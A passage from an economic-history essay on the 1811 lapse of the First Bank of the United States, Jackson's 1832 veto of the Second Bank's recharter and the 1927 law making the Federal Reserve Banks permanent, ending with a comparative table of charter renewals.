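Opponents also complained that foreigners owned three-quarters of the stock and therefore influenced the bank. Cowen calls the charge of foreign control false, because the charter barred foreign shareholders from electing directors.

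State banks had a more practical reason to oppose renewal. The First Bank received their notes in the course of business and could present them for payment in gold or silver, which limited how many notes the state banks could safely issue. According to the ABA Banking Journal, they resented this power and lobbied against the new charter. They also stood to gain the government's deposits if the First Bank closed. Their numbers had grown greatly since 1791, when the country had three banks.

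Cowen concludes that the bank's end had very little to do with banking. Hamilton's Federalist Party had lost power, and Clinton's vote was partly due to his quarrel with the administration. But the success of banking had created competitors who wanted the national bank gone. Because a single vote decided the contest, their lobbying could easily have mattered as much as party loyalty or constitutional principle.

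### The War of 1812 and the second charter

Congress gave the First Bank no extra time to wind up its business, so the shareholders set up a trust to sell its assets. Fifteen months later the United States went to war with Britain.

Customs duties were the government's main source of revenue, and the war cut them sharply. The Philadelphia Fed's *The Second Bank of the United States* reports that imports fell from $53 million in 1811 to $13 million in 1814. Congress was slow to raise other taxes, and New England, where the war was unpopular, lent little. The government borrowed more from state banks, which issued more notes, and in 1814 most banks outside New England stopped exchanging their notes for gold and silver.

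As a result, Clay said, about three hundred banks were issuing notes that differed in value from place to place. Taxpayers whose notes had kept more of their value paid more, so Kentuckians, for example, paid more than people in Ohio. He said the Treasury also collected notes in places where it did not need them, but could not spend them elsewhere without a loss.

The lapse of the first Bank's charter in 1811 probably explains the disorder in the currency better than it explains the shortage of revenue. A national bank could have restrained the state banks and moved the government's money around the country, but it could not have restored foreign trade or made Congress raise taxes.

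Some wealthy investors also wanted a new bank because they expected it to raise the value of their government securities. In 1813 the financiers John Jacob Astor, Stephen Girard and David Parish had agreed to buy $9 million of these securities. In January 1814, a group of 150 New York businessmen petitioned Congress for a national bank.

That April Madison supported the idea, but he dropped it when he heard rumours of peace. In January 1815 he vetoed a bank bill, though he raised no constitutional objection. He said Congress, presidents and judges had recognised the validity of such a bank too often to reopen the question. In February news of peace arrived, and Congress put off yet another bill.

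The currency problem outlasted the war, however, and in December 1815 Madison asked Congress to deal with it. He signed the charter of the Second Bank on 10 April 1816. Clay supported the charter, saying the war had shown him he was wrong to think the government could rely on local banks.

The new charter ran for twenty years, until 3 March 1836. The bank had a capital of $35 million, more than three times its predecessor's, and the government again supplied a fifth. The president appointed five of the twenty-five directors. The bank paid the government a bonus of $1.5 million, and Congress promised to create no other bank during the term, except some small ones in the District of Columbia.

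### The Second Bank and its enemies

The Second Bank controlled other banks in much the same way as the First. *Jackson, Biddle, and the Bank of the United States* (Hammond, 1947) explains the method. Importers paid customs duties mostly in state banks' notes, which the government deposited with the Second Bank. The Second Bank then asked each issuer to redeem its notes in gold or silver. A bank that had lent carefully could pay promptly, but one that had lent too much had to reduce its lending.

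The Second Bank's first president, William Jones, lent recklessly and nearly bankrupted it within three years. His successor, Langdon Cheves, saved it by cutting its loans and demanding payment from other banks, but a severe depression followed and many people blamed the bank. Nicholas Biddle took over in 1823 and ran it much better. The Region, a magazine of the Minneapolis Fed, reports that most scholars credit the bank with helping the economy grow steadily in the 1820s and early 1830s.

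By then the bank had also won its main court case, *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), in which the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could create a national bank and that states could not tax its branches.

But the number of other banks had grown from 31 in 1801 to 329 in 1829, according to figures cited by Hammond, and many of them wanted to be free of Biddle's control. When a Senate committee asked Biddle whether he had ever oppressed the state banks, he answered that he never had, although he could have destroyed nearly all of them. He meant to reassure the senators, but Jackson later used the remark as evidence that the bank was too powerful.

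Jackson had distrusted banks since he nearly lost everything in a land deal, when the buyers paid in paper notes and then went bankrupt. He thought only gold and silver were proper money. In his first annual message as president, in December 1829, he questioned whether the bank was constitutional and urged Congress to consider its future early.

Some of Jackson's supporters wanted to abolish paper money, while others, including state bankers and speculators, wanted to issue more of it. Both groups could gain from destroying the national bank, but only one could get what it wanted afterwards.

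### The early application of 1832

According to III Publishing, Biddle asked Congress for a new charter on 9 January 1832, more than four years before the old one expired. The Miller Center's *Jackson opposes Second Bank of the United States* says that Clay and Daniel Webster, both now senators, had persuaded him to do so. Clay was running against Jackson in that autumn's presidential election. The two senators thought Jackson would not dare to veto a renewal just before the vote, and that if he did, they could use the veto against him.

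Neither adviser was neutral. Webster was one of the bank's lawyers, a director of its Boston branch, a frequent borrower and a friend of Biddle's, according to a passage quoted in Varsity Tutors' *Part 2 of Daniel Webster and the War on the Second Bank*. Clay needed an issue for his 1832 campaign, four years before the bank needed a new charter.

Jackson's allies in the House obtained an inquiry into the bank. The committee's seven members disagreed and produced three reports. Four members upheld many of the accusations, including one that the bank had used loans to win the support of newspapers, and recommended putting the bill aside.

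Congress passed the bill anyway. It would have extended the charter for fifteen years from March 1836, in return for $200,000 a year. The Senate passed it on 11 June, according to the article *National bank veto*, and the House on 3 July. HistoryCentral gives the House vote as 107 to 85. Overriding a veto would have required 128 of those 192 votes.

Jackson vetoed the bill on 10 July. Three days later the Senate voted again, and Voteview's *22nd Congress > Senate > Vote 277* records 22 votes for the bill and 19 against. Overriding the veto required 28 votes, so the attempt failed and the House never voted on it.

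### The veto message

In his veto message of July 10, 1832, Jackson objected both to any bank of this kind and to the terms of this particular bill. Some of his arguments conflict. Clay pointed out that Jackson objected to the bank's paying any bonus and also complained that it was too small.

#### Monopoly

Jackson wrote that the bank had a monopoly of the federal government's "favor and support", and almost a monopoly of foreign and domestic exchange, the business of moving money between distant places. Senator Webster replied the next day, in his *Speech on the President's Veto of the Bank Bill*, that the bank had only the powers such institutions usually had. He said some of these were necessarily exclusive, but they did not amount to a monopoly.

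Both had a point. Hundreds of other banks took deposits, made loans and issued notes, so the charter did not create a monopoly on banking. But none of them could obtain a federal charter or hold the government's deposits on the same terms. This privilege was narrower than the East India Company's, which had excluded competitors from a whole trade.

Jackson also found that the bill would give state banks a new privilege. They could pay their debts to the national bank with notes from any of its branches, but private citizens could not. A Philadelphia merchant with notes from the St. Louis branch would have to sell them at a discount or send them to St. Louis. Jackson thought this would give state banks a common interest with the national bank against everybody else.

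Jackson's most general argument answered the warning from the bank's supporters that closing it would cause great distress, because it would have to call in its loans. He replied that the bank had plenty of time and that a well-managed bank could close without much trouble. He added that the warning would never be less powerful, so if Congress accepted it now, it would have to keep renewing the charter forever.

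Webster and Clay answered that the bank had lent about $30 million in the West at 6% interest, where the going rate was at least 8%. Webster calculated that closing by March 1836 would force the bank to collect about $8 million a year while withdrawing its notes, so borrowers would have to repay their debts just as money became scarce. Clay added that Jackson called the interest a heavy burden on westerners, yet proposed to make them repay the whole debt in less than four years.

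One senator had asked when payment should come, if not now. Clay replied that the West was still young and would eventually build up enough of its own capital. He agreed that charters should not be perpetual, because it was wrong to bind later generations, but thought each generation could decide for itself at the end of a term.

This does not fully answer Jackson. If the bank kept growing along with the West, closing it could be just as painful in 1851 as in 1836. Clay's own comparison with 1811 shows how the problem had grown. Closing the First Bank had been much easier because it had less than a third of the Second's capital, one office west of the mountains instead of nine, and few debts to collect there.

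#### Foreign ownership

Foreigners, mostly British, held $8,405,500 of the $28 million in private stock, or 30%. Jackson feared that a foreign-owned bank would help the enemy in wartime. Foreign stockholders could not vote for directors, but he thought this made the danger worse, because as more stock went abroad, fewer Americans would have a vote in choosing directors, and a small group could control the bank by buying the rest of the stock.

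Jackson argued that the bill would speed this up through taxation, because it would help states tax their own residents' shares but not those held by foreigners. If the stock paid 7% a year and a state took 1%, a resident would keep 6% and a foreigner 7%. He estimated that this would make the stock worth 10% or 15% more to a foreigner. His figures actually give a difference of about 17% (7 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.17), so his conclusion follows if the states did impose the tax.

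Clay said the wartime argument favored the Bank, because British investors with $8 million in it would have a reason to want peace, and the United States would have the use of their money. Webster noted that Jackson was eager to repay some government debt at full value, although foreigners owned most of it, and nobody called that a gift to foreigners.

Foreign ownership was a better reason to amend the bill than to reject the bank. Jackson himself suggested banning sales of stock to foreigners, and Congress could have added that ban to the charter.

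The same figures support a stronger complaint about regions. The nine western and southwestern states held only about 0.5% of the bank's stock ($140,200) but produced 47% of its 1831 profit ($1.64 million of $3.46 million). Clay replied that trade, not the bank, drew money from the West to the East, and that the bank had cut the cost of sending it from 2.5% to 0.5% or less. Westerners could benefit from cheaper transfers and still resent that the profits went to stockholders elsewhere.

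#### Constitutionality after McCulloch v. Maryland

The bank's supporters thought the Supreme Court had settled the constitutional question in 1819. Jackson answered that Congress, the president and the courts must each judge the Constitution for themselves. He also counted two Congresses for a national bank, in 1791 and 1816, and two against, in 1811 and 1815. Clay objected that the Congress of 1815 was a poor example of opposition because it had passed a bank bill, which Madison vetoed.

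Jackson's second answer relied on the Court's reasoning. The Court had said that Congress could choose suitable means of carrying out its powers, and that judges should not decide how necessary those means were. Jackson concluded that the question belonged to Congress and the president, who had to approve its bills. He then went through the bank's powers and found many of them unnecessary. He cited the bonus as evidence. The government did not charge its agents for the privilege of serving it, he argued, so the bank must be paying for something that benefited its shareholders.

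One of Jackson's objections applies to any exclusive charter. Congress had promised in 1816 not to create another bank for twenty years, and the bill would have extended the promise for fifteen more. Jackson argued that one Congress could not limit the discretion of later ones. The Constitution allowed Congress to grant temporary monopolies to authors and inventors, and he took this to mean that it could not grant others.

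If legislatures can never bind their successors, they cannot sell a guaranteed term. Investors would have to treat every charter as if it could end at the next election, and would pay much less for it. Jackson's argument is hard to limit to banks, since a government that borrows for twenty years also restricts what later legislatures can do. But his argument is stronger against a promise not to use a power than against a promise to repay a debt.

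Webster accused Jackson of claiming a right to ignore the courts. In *Speech on the Presidential Veto of the Bank Bill*, another edition of the same address, Webster argued that only judges could decide whether an existing law was constitutional. But he accepted that a president could consider constitutionality when deciding whether to sign a bill, as Jackson had done. Jackson had not refused to obey the charter of 1816, so Webster's warning was about what a president might later do with the same reasoning.

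According to the editor's introduction to Jackson's *Veto Message Regarding the Bank of the United States*, earlier presidents had vetoed bills only when they doubted the bills were constitutional, but Jackson vetoed the Bank bill partly because he thought it was bad policy.

#### Price

Jackson thought Congress was selling the privilege far too cheaply. He estimated that the $28 million of private stock would sell for 50% above its face value under the new charter, or $42 million, even after allowing for the yearly payments to the government. He put the value of the monopoly at $17 million and the price at $3 million, in fifteen payments of $200,000. He did not show how he reached $17 million, but he seems to have added the payments back to the gain on the stock:

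$42 million − $28 million + $3 million = $17 million

However, $3 million spread over fifteen years is worth less than $3 million at once. If money earned 6% a year and the bank paid at the end of each year, the payments would be worth the following when the new term began:

$200,000 × (1 − 1.06⁻¹⁵) ÷ 0.06 ≈ $1.94 million

This makes the price look even lower, but the shareholders' gain is still $14 million. Jackson had also counted the payments at their full $3 million when he valued the monopoly, so his valuation falls too, to $15.94 million.

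The gain itself is more doubtful. Hammond notes that Biddle had kept dividends down and built up reserves, which belonged to the shareholders whether or not Congress renewed the charter. Some of the $14 million would have reflected those reserves and the bank's good management. Lord North made a similar point about the Bank of England in 1781.

Elsewhere in the message, Jackson used a better measure, one that counts only the change the bill would cause. He wrote that renewal would raise the stock price by 20% or 30%, a gain of at least $7 million. This figure may be too low if investors already expected renewal and had bid up the price.

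| Method | Value of the privilege | Price | Price as a share of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson's own figures | $17 million | $3 million | 18% |
| $14 million gain, payments discounted at 6% | $15.94 million | $1.94 million | 12% |
| $7 million gain, payments discounted at 6% | $8.94 million | $1.94 million | 22% |

Even by the method most favorable to the bank, Congress would have charged less than a quarter of what the privilege was worth under the bill. To capture the $7 million as well, it would have needed to charge about $920,000 a year.

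All of this relies on Jackson's guesses about the stock price, and Webster said there was no evidence for them. He added that the bank would pay twice as much for fifteen years as it had paid for twenty. That is true, but it does not show either price was fair. Jackson left out that the government owned a fifth of the bank, so it would have shared in any rise in the stock.

Jackson proposed an auction to avoid guessing the charter's value. Congress could create a new bank with the same privileges, sell its stock to the highest bidders and keep whatever they paid above face value. He wrote that a group of wealthy citizens had already offered to take a charter on better terms and that Congress had ignored them. An auction would have priced the charter separately from the old bank's reserves and reputation, but it would not have settled who should bear the cost of moving $30 million of western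 loans from one bank to another.

### The removal of the deposits

Clay had planned the campaign around the veto, but Jackson easily won re-election in the autumn of 1832 and treated the result as proof that voters wanted the bank gone. The bank's charter still had more than three years left, and Jackson did not have the votes in Congress to revoke it.

Jackson could, however, remove the government's deposits. According to the Miller Center's *Censured but not impeached*, the charter gave this power to the Treasury secretary, who had to explain the reasons to Congress. The House had just voted by a large majority to leave the money where it was. The Museum of American Finance's *Speech on the Bank of the United States* recounts that William Duane, the Treasury secretary, refused to move the deposits, so Jackson replaced him with Roger Taney, who agreed. Even some supporters of the veto thought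 the removal was illegal and unwise.

By the end of 1833 most of the government's money was in state banks chosen by Jackson's administration. Critics called them "pet" banks. The national bank still had its charter and its promise of no federal competitor, but it had lost its largest customer. It had also lost much of its control over other banks, because that control depended on receiving their notes through the government's account. James I had weakened the East India Company in a similar way, by licensing rivals while its charter was still in force.

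Biddle responded by cutting the bank's lending and calling in loans. Some cuts were unavoidable because the bank had lost so much in deposits, but the Philadelphia Fed says he also wanted to cause enough hardship to force Jackson to return the deposits. A short recession followed in 1833–34. It seemed to confirm Jackson's claim that one private banker had too much power over the economy, rather than turning the public against him. In April 1834 the House voted against a new charter and for leaving the deposits in the state banks.

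### The bank's second life in Pennsylvania

Biddle saved the corporation by obtaining a charter from the state of Pennsylvania a few weeks before the federal charter ended in March 1836, according to the article *Bank War*. The bank could go on lending and issuing notes, but without any federal privilege.

The new bank was soon in trouble. In May 1837 banks across the country stopped paying out gold and silver. The table of contents of Sumner's *A History of Banking in all the Leading Nations* lists the Pennsylvania bank's large dealings in cotton, a second failure in 1839 and a final bankruptcy in 1840–41. By then New York had replaced Philadelphia as the country's banking centre, which the Encyclopedia of Greater Philadelphia's *Bank War* traces to the loss of the federal charter.

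Hammond argues that this failure unfairly made Jackson look right and Biddle wrong. The Pennsylvania bank did not have the federal bank's deposits or its duty to restrain other banks, so its collapse is weak evidence of how the federal bank would have done with a new charter. The collapse does count somewhat against Biddle's judgment, since nobody had forced the bank to take the risk of dealing in cotton.

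Webster's prediction of ruin in the West did not come true when he had expected either. A land boom followed the recession of 1833–34, and state banks, which numbered 788 by 1837, supplied plenty of credit. Hammond blames Jackson for making the boom worse by moving federal money to banks that were more likely to lend it to speculators. The country therefore replaced the national bank's loans more easily than Webster had expected, but with less stable credit.

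### Did the early application cause the defeat?

Historians disagree about why Biddle applied so early and whether this lost him the charter. In the Miller Center's account, Clay and Webster persuaded him to gamble on the election. HistoryCentral gives Biddle a larger part, saying he had come to believe Jackson would oppose renewal and hoped to outmanoeuvre him by acting before the election.

Those who blame the timing can point to signs that a compromise was possible. Most of Jackson's cabinet favoured renewal, his Treasury secretary had recommended it at the start of the session, and many of his supporters in Congress liked the bank. Jackson wrote in his veto message that he would gladly have drafted an acceptable charter if anyone had asked him. But Biddle applied in an election year with the help of Jackson's opponent, which made it very hard for Jackson to agree without appearing to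 lose.

The bank may also have lost votes because Democrats who liked it had more reason to stand by their president in an election year. More of them might have sided with the bank in a non-election year, although a two-thirds majority would still have been difficult to reach.

Hammond gives more weight to the state banks and doubts that Jackson's followers could have destroyed the national bank without them. The state banks would have opposed the national bank whenever Biddle applied for a new charter, and their numbers were growing quickly, so their opposition would probably have been stronger in 1834 or 1835.

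Waiting could also have achieved only so much, because Jackson's second term ran until March 1837, a year after the charter ended. After his re-election, the bank could get a renewal only with his consent or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Webster thought Jackson's consent was impossible, because the veto rejected every essential feature of the existing bank and named no terms that Jackson would accept. Given the friendly cabinet, private talks might have produced such terms, but they would have had to overcome opinions about banks that Jackson had held for decades.

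Biddle's early application for a new charter probably did more to hasten the bank's decline than to cause its defeat. If he had waited, Jackson might have had less reason to remove the federal deposits in 1833, and the bank could have spent its last years preparing to close instead of fighting Jackson.

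## The Federal Reserve Banks, 1913 to 1927: a fixed term removed before it ran out

The Federal Reserve Act of 1913 gave the Federal Reserve Banks, which do most of the central banking in the United States, twenty-year charters. In 1927, more than seven years before the charters ran out, Congress let the banks continue until it chose to dissolve them. The change was part of a long banking bill that was controversial for a different reason.

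### The twenty-year clause

Congress began planning a new banking system after a financial panic in 1907. The Kansas City Fed's *The Political History of Central Banking in the United States* explains that the public feared giving Wall Street or Washington too much power, so Congress created regional Reserve Banks instead of one central bank. The twelve Banks opened on 16 November 1914. Commercial banks that joined the system owned the Reserve Banks' shares and kept reserves with them.

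Chest of Books' *Federal Reserve Banks* reproduces the original wording, which gave each Reserve Bank "succession for a period of twenty years from its organization". Succession is a corporation's continued existence as its owners and officers change. Both Banks of the United States had received the same term. The Reserve Banks' term would have run out in 1934. Without a new law, they would then have lost their power to hold reserves, lend and issue notes, and had to wind up their business.

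The clause also allowed Congress to dissolve a Reserve Bank before its twenty years were up, so the shareholders, unlike the Bank of England's first subscribers, had no guaranteed term.

The shareholders also had less to gain from a renewal. Senator William King of Utah said in a debate printed in *Proceedings and Debates of the Sixty-Ninth Congress* (Congressional Record, 1926) that member banks could receive no more than 6% a year on their capital, and that the government took the rest of the profit as a franchise tax. Renewal therefore could not bring shareholders the kind of windfall that Andrew Jackson had calculated in 1832, and Congress had little reason to bargain for a bonus. King pointed out, though, that the Reserve Banks could avoid the tax by lowering their interest rates to reduce profits. He also complained about their high salaries and expensive new buildings.

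### Who wanted a permanent charter

*McFadden Act of 1927*, an essay by Richardson, Park and colleagues on the Federal Reserve's history website, traces the early renewal to the fate of the two earlier national banks. Everybody knew that Congress had refused to recharter them, which made the Reserve Banks' future uncertain. The system was also popular. The economy had grown quickly since 1914, recessions had been short, and the Federal Reserve note, one of many kinds of dollar when the Banks opened, had become one of the world's leading currencies.

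This explanation is plausible, but Richardson and colleagues overstate the consensus when they write that bankers, businessmen and politicians agreed that the system had achieved its goals. In the Senate debate of May 1926, Thomas Heflin of Alabama accused the Federal Reserve Board of working with New York bankers to cause a panic in 1920. King thought the system had been "the rock of our salvation" during the First World War, but he wanted a committee to investigate its policies before Congress passed any major banking law. He quoted Henry Parker Willis, a banking expert, who had told senators that there was no emergency and that they should postpone the bill.

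It is less clear who asked for the permanent charter. The House passed the bill without one, and the Senate added it. George McLean, chairman of the Senate banking committee, told the Senate that the Federal Reserve Board had requested another section, on how much the Reserve Banks could lend against one borrower's debts, but he did not mention the charter.

The change may have followed a wider move away from fixed terms for banks. Ordinary national banks, which the federal government chartered, had also started with twenty-year charters. According to *National banking under the Federal Reserve System*, Congress allowed them twenty-year extensions in 1882 and 1902. In 1921 the Comptroller of the Currency, their regulator, offered Congress a choice between another twenty-year extension and perpetual charters, and the House passed the perpetual version.

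Business groups supported this too. *The National Chamber of Commerce* lists the policies that the Chamber put to its members in April 1925, including indeterminate national bank charters, which Congress could end at any time. The Senate proposed almost the same terms for the Reserve Banks a year later. The similarity suggests that senators would have found such a clause unremarkable, though it does not prove that the Chamber asked for the Reserve Banks' clause.

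### The quarrel over branches

The rest of the bill was far more controversial, mainly because of branch banking. A national bank generally had to operate from a single building, while 22 states let the banks they chartered open branches. National banks complained that they could not compete. McLean told the Senate that 290 of them had left the Federal Reserve System between 1919 and 1925 and reorganised outside it, though he did not know how many had left to open branches. Senator James Reed of Missouri replied that national banks were also leaving in states that prohibited branches, because state charters allowed them to enter other kinds of business.

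The House and Senate both wanted to let national banks open branches in their home cities in states that already allowed branching. In the other 26 states, the House version would have barred national banks from opening branches even if a state later allowed branching. The Senate removed this restriction by 60 votes to 17 on 13 May 1926 and passed the bill the same day.

No senator discussed the Reserve Banks' new charter during that day's debate. Reed came closest when he praised Jackson for destroying the Second Bank and warned that branch banking would create a monopoly of money. But he wanted to protect the Federal Reserve, and feared that Congress would weaken it by copying the states' looser rules. The system's division into twelve regional Banks probably made it more acceptable to him, since he objected to putting the whole country's credit under one institution.

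The House of Representatives' *Amendments to Banking Laws* (1926), the 15 June report by negotiators from the two houses, proposed a compromise on the charter. The Reserve Banks would get another fifty years after their original term, and a committee of six members of Congress would investigate how federal banking laws had affected prices since 1914. The committee could spend no more than $2,000. The Reserve Banks opened in 1914, so the inquiry would have been partly a review of their record, though a very small one.

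| Stage | How long the Reserve Banks would last |
|---|---|
| Act of 1913 | Twenty years from organisation, to 1934 |
| House bill | No change |
| Senate bill, May 1926 | Until Congress dissolved them or they forfeited their charters by breaking the law |
| Proposed compromise, June 1926 | Fifty more years, to 1984 |
| Act of February 1927 | Until Congress dissolves them or they forfeit their charters by breaking the law |

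The argument over branches continued after the compromise on the charter. In January 1927 the negotiators reported in the House of Representatives' *Amendments to Banking Laws* (1927) that they still could not agree. Five days later the House voted 228 to 166 for an amended version of the Senate's rules on branches, according to Voteview's *69th Congress > House > Vote 89*. In February the Senate voted to limit debate on the bill. *Time* magazine reported that this was only the third time the Senate had limited debate since adopting a rule allowing it in 1917.

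The Senate passed the final version by 71 votes to 17 on 16 February, and President Calvin Coolidge signed it nine days later. By then the two houses had dropped the fifty-year limit and the inquiry into prices. Neither of the negotiators' reports explains why.

The size of the Senate majority is weak evidence of support for a permanent charter, because the single vote recorded in Voteview's *69th Congress > Senate > Vote 207* was on a package of changes that covered both the charter and branch banking. Rajan and Ramcharan (2016) found in *Constituencies and Legislation* that House members were more likely to oppose the act if their districts had concentrated landownership and expensive credit. This pattern fits a dispute about competition between local banks much better than one about how long the Reserve Banks should last.

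Combining the charter with branch banking helped the charter avoid scrutiny, but a quarrel about branches delayed it for nine months. The delay did no harm because the old term had seven years left. The First Bank of the United States made its last application much closer to its deadline, and a similar delay would have caused its charter to expire.

### What Congress kept and what it gave up

Congress kept its power over the Reserve Banks. The amended act, as published by the Federal Reserve, lets each Bank continue "until dissolved by Act of Congress" or until it forfeits its charter for breaking the law. The act's final section reserves the right to amend it. Congress has since changed the section on the Reserve Banks many times, most recently in 2010.

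A majority that wanted to abolish the Banks therefore had the same legal power after 1927 as before. The change mattered when Congress could not agree, because inaction would no longer close the Banks. Inaction had closed the First Bank in 1811. Leaving aside veto overrides, the fixed term would have let the House, the Senate or the president end the Reserve Banks in 1934 by refusing to renew their charters, whereas each can now keep them open by refusing to pass or sign a law that closes them.

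Some made-up numbers illustrate the difference. Suppose that the House, the Senate and the president each have a probability *p* of wanting the Banks to continue, and that they decide independently. The chance that the Banks survive is then:

with a fixed term, p³

with an open-ended charter, 1 − (1 − p)³

If *p* is 80%, the Banks have a 51% chance of surviving the end of a fixed term and a 99% chance of surviving a decision on whether to abolish them. The real difference would be smaller, because the same party often controls more than one of the three and the same events influence them all. If all three always agreed, the chance would be 80% in both cases.

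A deadline also gives critics a reason to organise, as it did for the East India Company's opponents. It gives them a chance to demand changes too, because the institution's supporters need a new law to renew it. After 1927, critics of the Federal Reserve first had to persuade Congress to take up the subject.

### Would Congress have renewed the charter in the Depression?

Richardson and colleagues suggest that the early renewal may have saved the Federal Reserve, because Congress would otherwise have debated the charter during the Great Depression. They offer no evidence beyond the timing.

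The timing is a fair reason for concern, since thousands of banks failed in the early 1930s and the Federal Reserve did not prevent the failures. Congress was already dissatisfied with how the Reserve Banks' credit was being used. In March 1932 the Senate Committee on Banking and Currency held hearings, printed as *Operation of the National and Federal Reserve Banking Systems* (1932), on a bill to make the use of the Reserve Banks' assets safer. The bill's sponsor, Carter Glass of Virginia, wanted to stop speculators from using Federal Reserve credit. *Time* reported that bankers condemned his first draft and the Federal Reserve sharply criticised his second.

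But *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021) examines seven major financial laws, from the Federal Reserve Act to the pandemic relief act of 2020, and finds no consistent pattern of Congress responding to crises. We can't reliably predict what Congress will do from a crisis alone, so we need evidence about what it wanted in the 1930s.

The best evidence of Congress's intentions is what it did to the Reserve Banks when no deadline forced it to act. Glass introduced a new version of his bill, the U.S. Senate's *To provide for the safer and more effective use of the assets* (1933), on 10 May, and a banking act became law on 16 June. The act required each Reserve Bank to watch for member banks that used credit for speculation, and allowed the Board in Washington to cut off those that did. In August 1935 Congress required the Board's approval for the appointment of each Reserve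 Bank's president. These laws gave the Banks new duties and brought them under closer central control, which suggests that Congress did not want to close them.

This evidence is especially useful because a charter that expired in 1934 would have left the final decision to the Congress that passed the act of 1933, unless an earlier Congress had already renewed it. The evidence is still indirect, because members who voted to reform the Reserve Banks did not have to vote on whether to keep them. Some might have supported stricter rules for a system they could not abolish, but opposed giving it another twenty years.

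Closing the Reserve Banks would also have been much harder than closing either of the earlier national banks. By McLean's estimate, they held about $3 billion of other banks' reserves in 1926. Congress would have had to move those reserves elsewhere and replace the Federal Reserve notes in circulation, just as the public was losing confidence in banks. Even members who blamed the Federal Reserve for the crisis would have had a strong reason to extend its charter for a few years while they designed a replacement.

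An accidental lapse was a more realistic danger than a deliberate refusal. Congress would probably have combined renewal with banking reform, as it had in 1927, and branch banking was still holding up reform in January 1933. According to Time's *The Senate*, senators that month voted 52 to 17 to let national banks open branches only in states that allowed state banks to do so, and considered another motion to limit debate. *The Senate* also reports that Huey Long of Louisiana told Glass during the debate that he knew far more about branch banking than Glass did. With the charter about to expire, a few determined senators could have demanded concessions on branches in return for letting the renewal pass.

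The most likely results would therefore have been a renewal with the reforms of 1933 attached, or a short extension while Congress kept arguing. Either would have kept the Reserve Banks open, but a short extension would have left depositors and member banks unsure what would happen when it ended. In return, Congress would have had to decide openly whether the Federal Reserve's record justified another term, a question it could avoid in 1933 and 1935.

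## What decided renewal or expiry across the cases

Governments usually ended an exclusive privilege when organised outsiders wanted the business and the people deciding believed those outsiders could do it. A government's need for money had more effect on when it renewed a charter and at what price.

The table lists 29 decisions. "Years left" counts the years to the option date, or to the end of the grant if that end was fixed or the government had already given notice.

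| Holder | Year | Term set, or ending | Years left | Payment | Organised opponents | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch East India Company | 1622–23 | 21 years | 0 | No money; accounts and oversight for shareholders | Shareholders | Renewed |
| | 1642–47 | To 1672 (tentative) | 0 | Directors' seats; 1.5 million guilders (tentative) | Towns and provinces wanting seats | Renewed |
| | 1665 | To 1700 | 7 | A seat for Gouda | None recorded | Renewed |
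| | 1795 | To 1799 | 4 | None | The new regime | Nationalised |
| English East India Company | 1698 | Three years' notice | 3 | Rival lent £2 million | Whig syndicate | Lost to the rival |
| | 1708 | To about 1726 | 3 | £1.2 million lent without interest | None recorded | Renewed |
| | 1712 | To 1733 | About 14 | None recorded | None recorded | Renewed |
| | 1730 | To 1766 | 3 | £200,000 and lower interest | Merchants of three ports | Renewed |
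| | 1744 | To 1780 | 22 | £1 million lent at 3% | None recorded | Renewed |
| | 1781 | To 1791 | 0 | £400,000 and a share of high dividends | None recorded | Renewed |
| | 1793 | 20 years | 1 | £500,000 a year, mostly unpaid | Provincial towns, private traders | Slightly narrowed |
| | 1813 | 20 years, China only | Under 1 | None recorded | Provincial towns | Narrowed |
| | 1833 | China monopoly ending | Under 1 | Company gave up its commercial assets | Provincial towns, London agency houses | Monopoly lapsed; shareholders bought out |
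| Royal African Company | 1712 | 13 years ending | 0 | None | Separate traders, ports, planters | Lapsed |
| Hudson's Bay Company licence | 1838 | 21 years | 4½ | 5 shillings a year | None recorded | Renewed |
| | 1859 | 21 years ending | 0 | None | Canadian politicians | Lapsed |
| Hudson's Bay Company charter | 1869 | Perpetual | – | Company received £300,000 and land | Canada | Bought out |
| Bank of England | 1697, 1713, 1781, 1800 | 13 to 33 years | 5 to 19 | Cheap loans and help with government debt | Land Bank in 1696; critics in 1781 | Renewed |
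| | 1708, 1742, 1764 | 22 to 24 years | 0 or 1 | Cheap loans; £110,000 in 1764 | None recorded | Renewed |
| | 1833 | 21 years, break after 10 | 0 | £120,000 a year | Critics of its profits | Narrowed |
| | 1844 | To 1855, then until notice | 0 | £180,000 a year | No rival bidder | Renewed, then continued indefinitely |
| First Bank of the United States | 1811 | 20 years ending | Under 1 | None agreed | State banks | Lapsed |
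| Second Bank of the United States | 1832 | 15 years proposed | Nearly 4 | $200,000 a year offered | State banks, Jackson's supporters | Vetoed; lapsed in 1836 |
| Federal Reserve Banks | 1927 | No fixed term | Over 7 | None | None on this question | Made permanent |

### The government's need for money

The government's need for money would explain the English East India Company's bargains of 1698, 1708 and 1744, and most of the Bank of England's renewals before 1833. Having a legally sound charter did not remove the need to pay. Early in William III's reign, the judges advised that the East India Company's charter was valid, but according to company minutes quoted by Pettigrew and Van Cleve, the king still wanted to know what the company would offer.

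But governments also let monopolies end when they badly needed money. Britain was fighting one expensive war when the African duty expired in 1712 and another when Parliament opened the India trade in 1813. Neither company could help pay for these wars, because the Royal African Company was deep in debt and the East India Company wanted public help with its own debts. The government's need for money therefore protected only a company that had money or credit to offer. That need does not explain why the Federal Reserve Banks gained an open-ended charter in 1927 without paying for it, and it explains little about the Bank of England's renewal in 1833, when the government was offering to repay a loan.

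Tax revenue is a poorer guide to renewal than loans. By Bogart's figures, customs duties on the East India Company's trade supplied 4.9% of government revenue in 1710 and 4.7% in 1810, though by 1810 nearly all of the duties came from tea. Parliament kept the whole monopoly for a century after 1710 but opened the India trade in 1813.

Expected renewals of the Bank of England's charter may also partly explain the deficits that preceded them. Broz and Grossman assume that the government set its spending without regard to the charter, but they accept that ministers may have spent more because they expected a renewal to bring in funds.

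### Dependence on the holder

Governments usually kept a company in business if they relied on it for defence or administration. The Dutch company was fighting Spain in 1622, and the English company was helping to defend India in 1781 and 1793. In the 1690s the English company also bargained with William III over the price of saltpetre, which he needed for his war with France. The Bank of England also fits this pattern, since Lord North was already treating it as part of the constitution in 1781, according to Broz and Grossman, and other banks relied on its gold by 1833.

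The Royal African Company, by contrast, never became an arm of the state overseas. Pettigrew and Van Cleve compare its main station, Cape Coast, with the East India Company's town of Madras. Between the mid-seventeenth and early eighteenth centuries, Madras grew from a few thousand people to almost 100,000, while Cape Coast never had more than a few thousand. The growth of Madras gave the East India Company local merchants to trade with and a population to tax.

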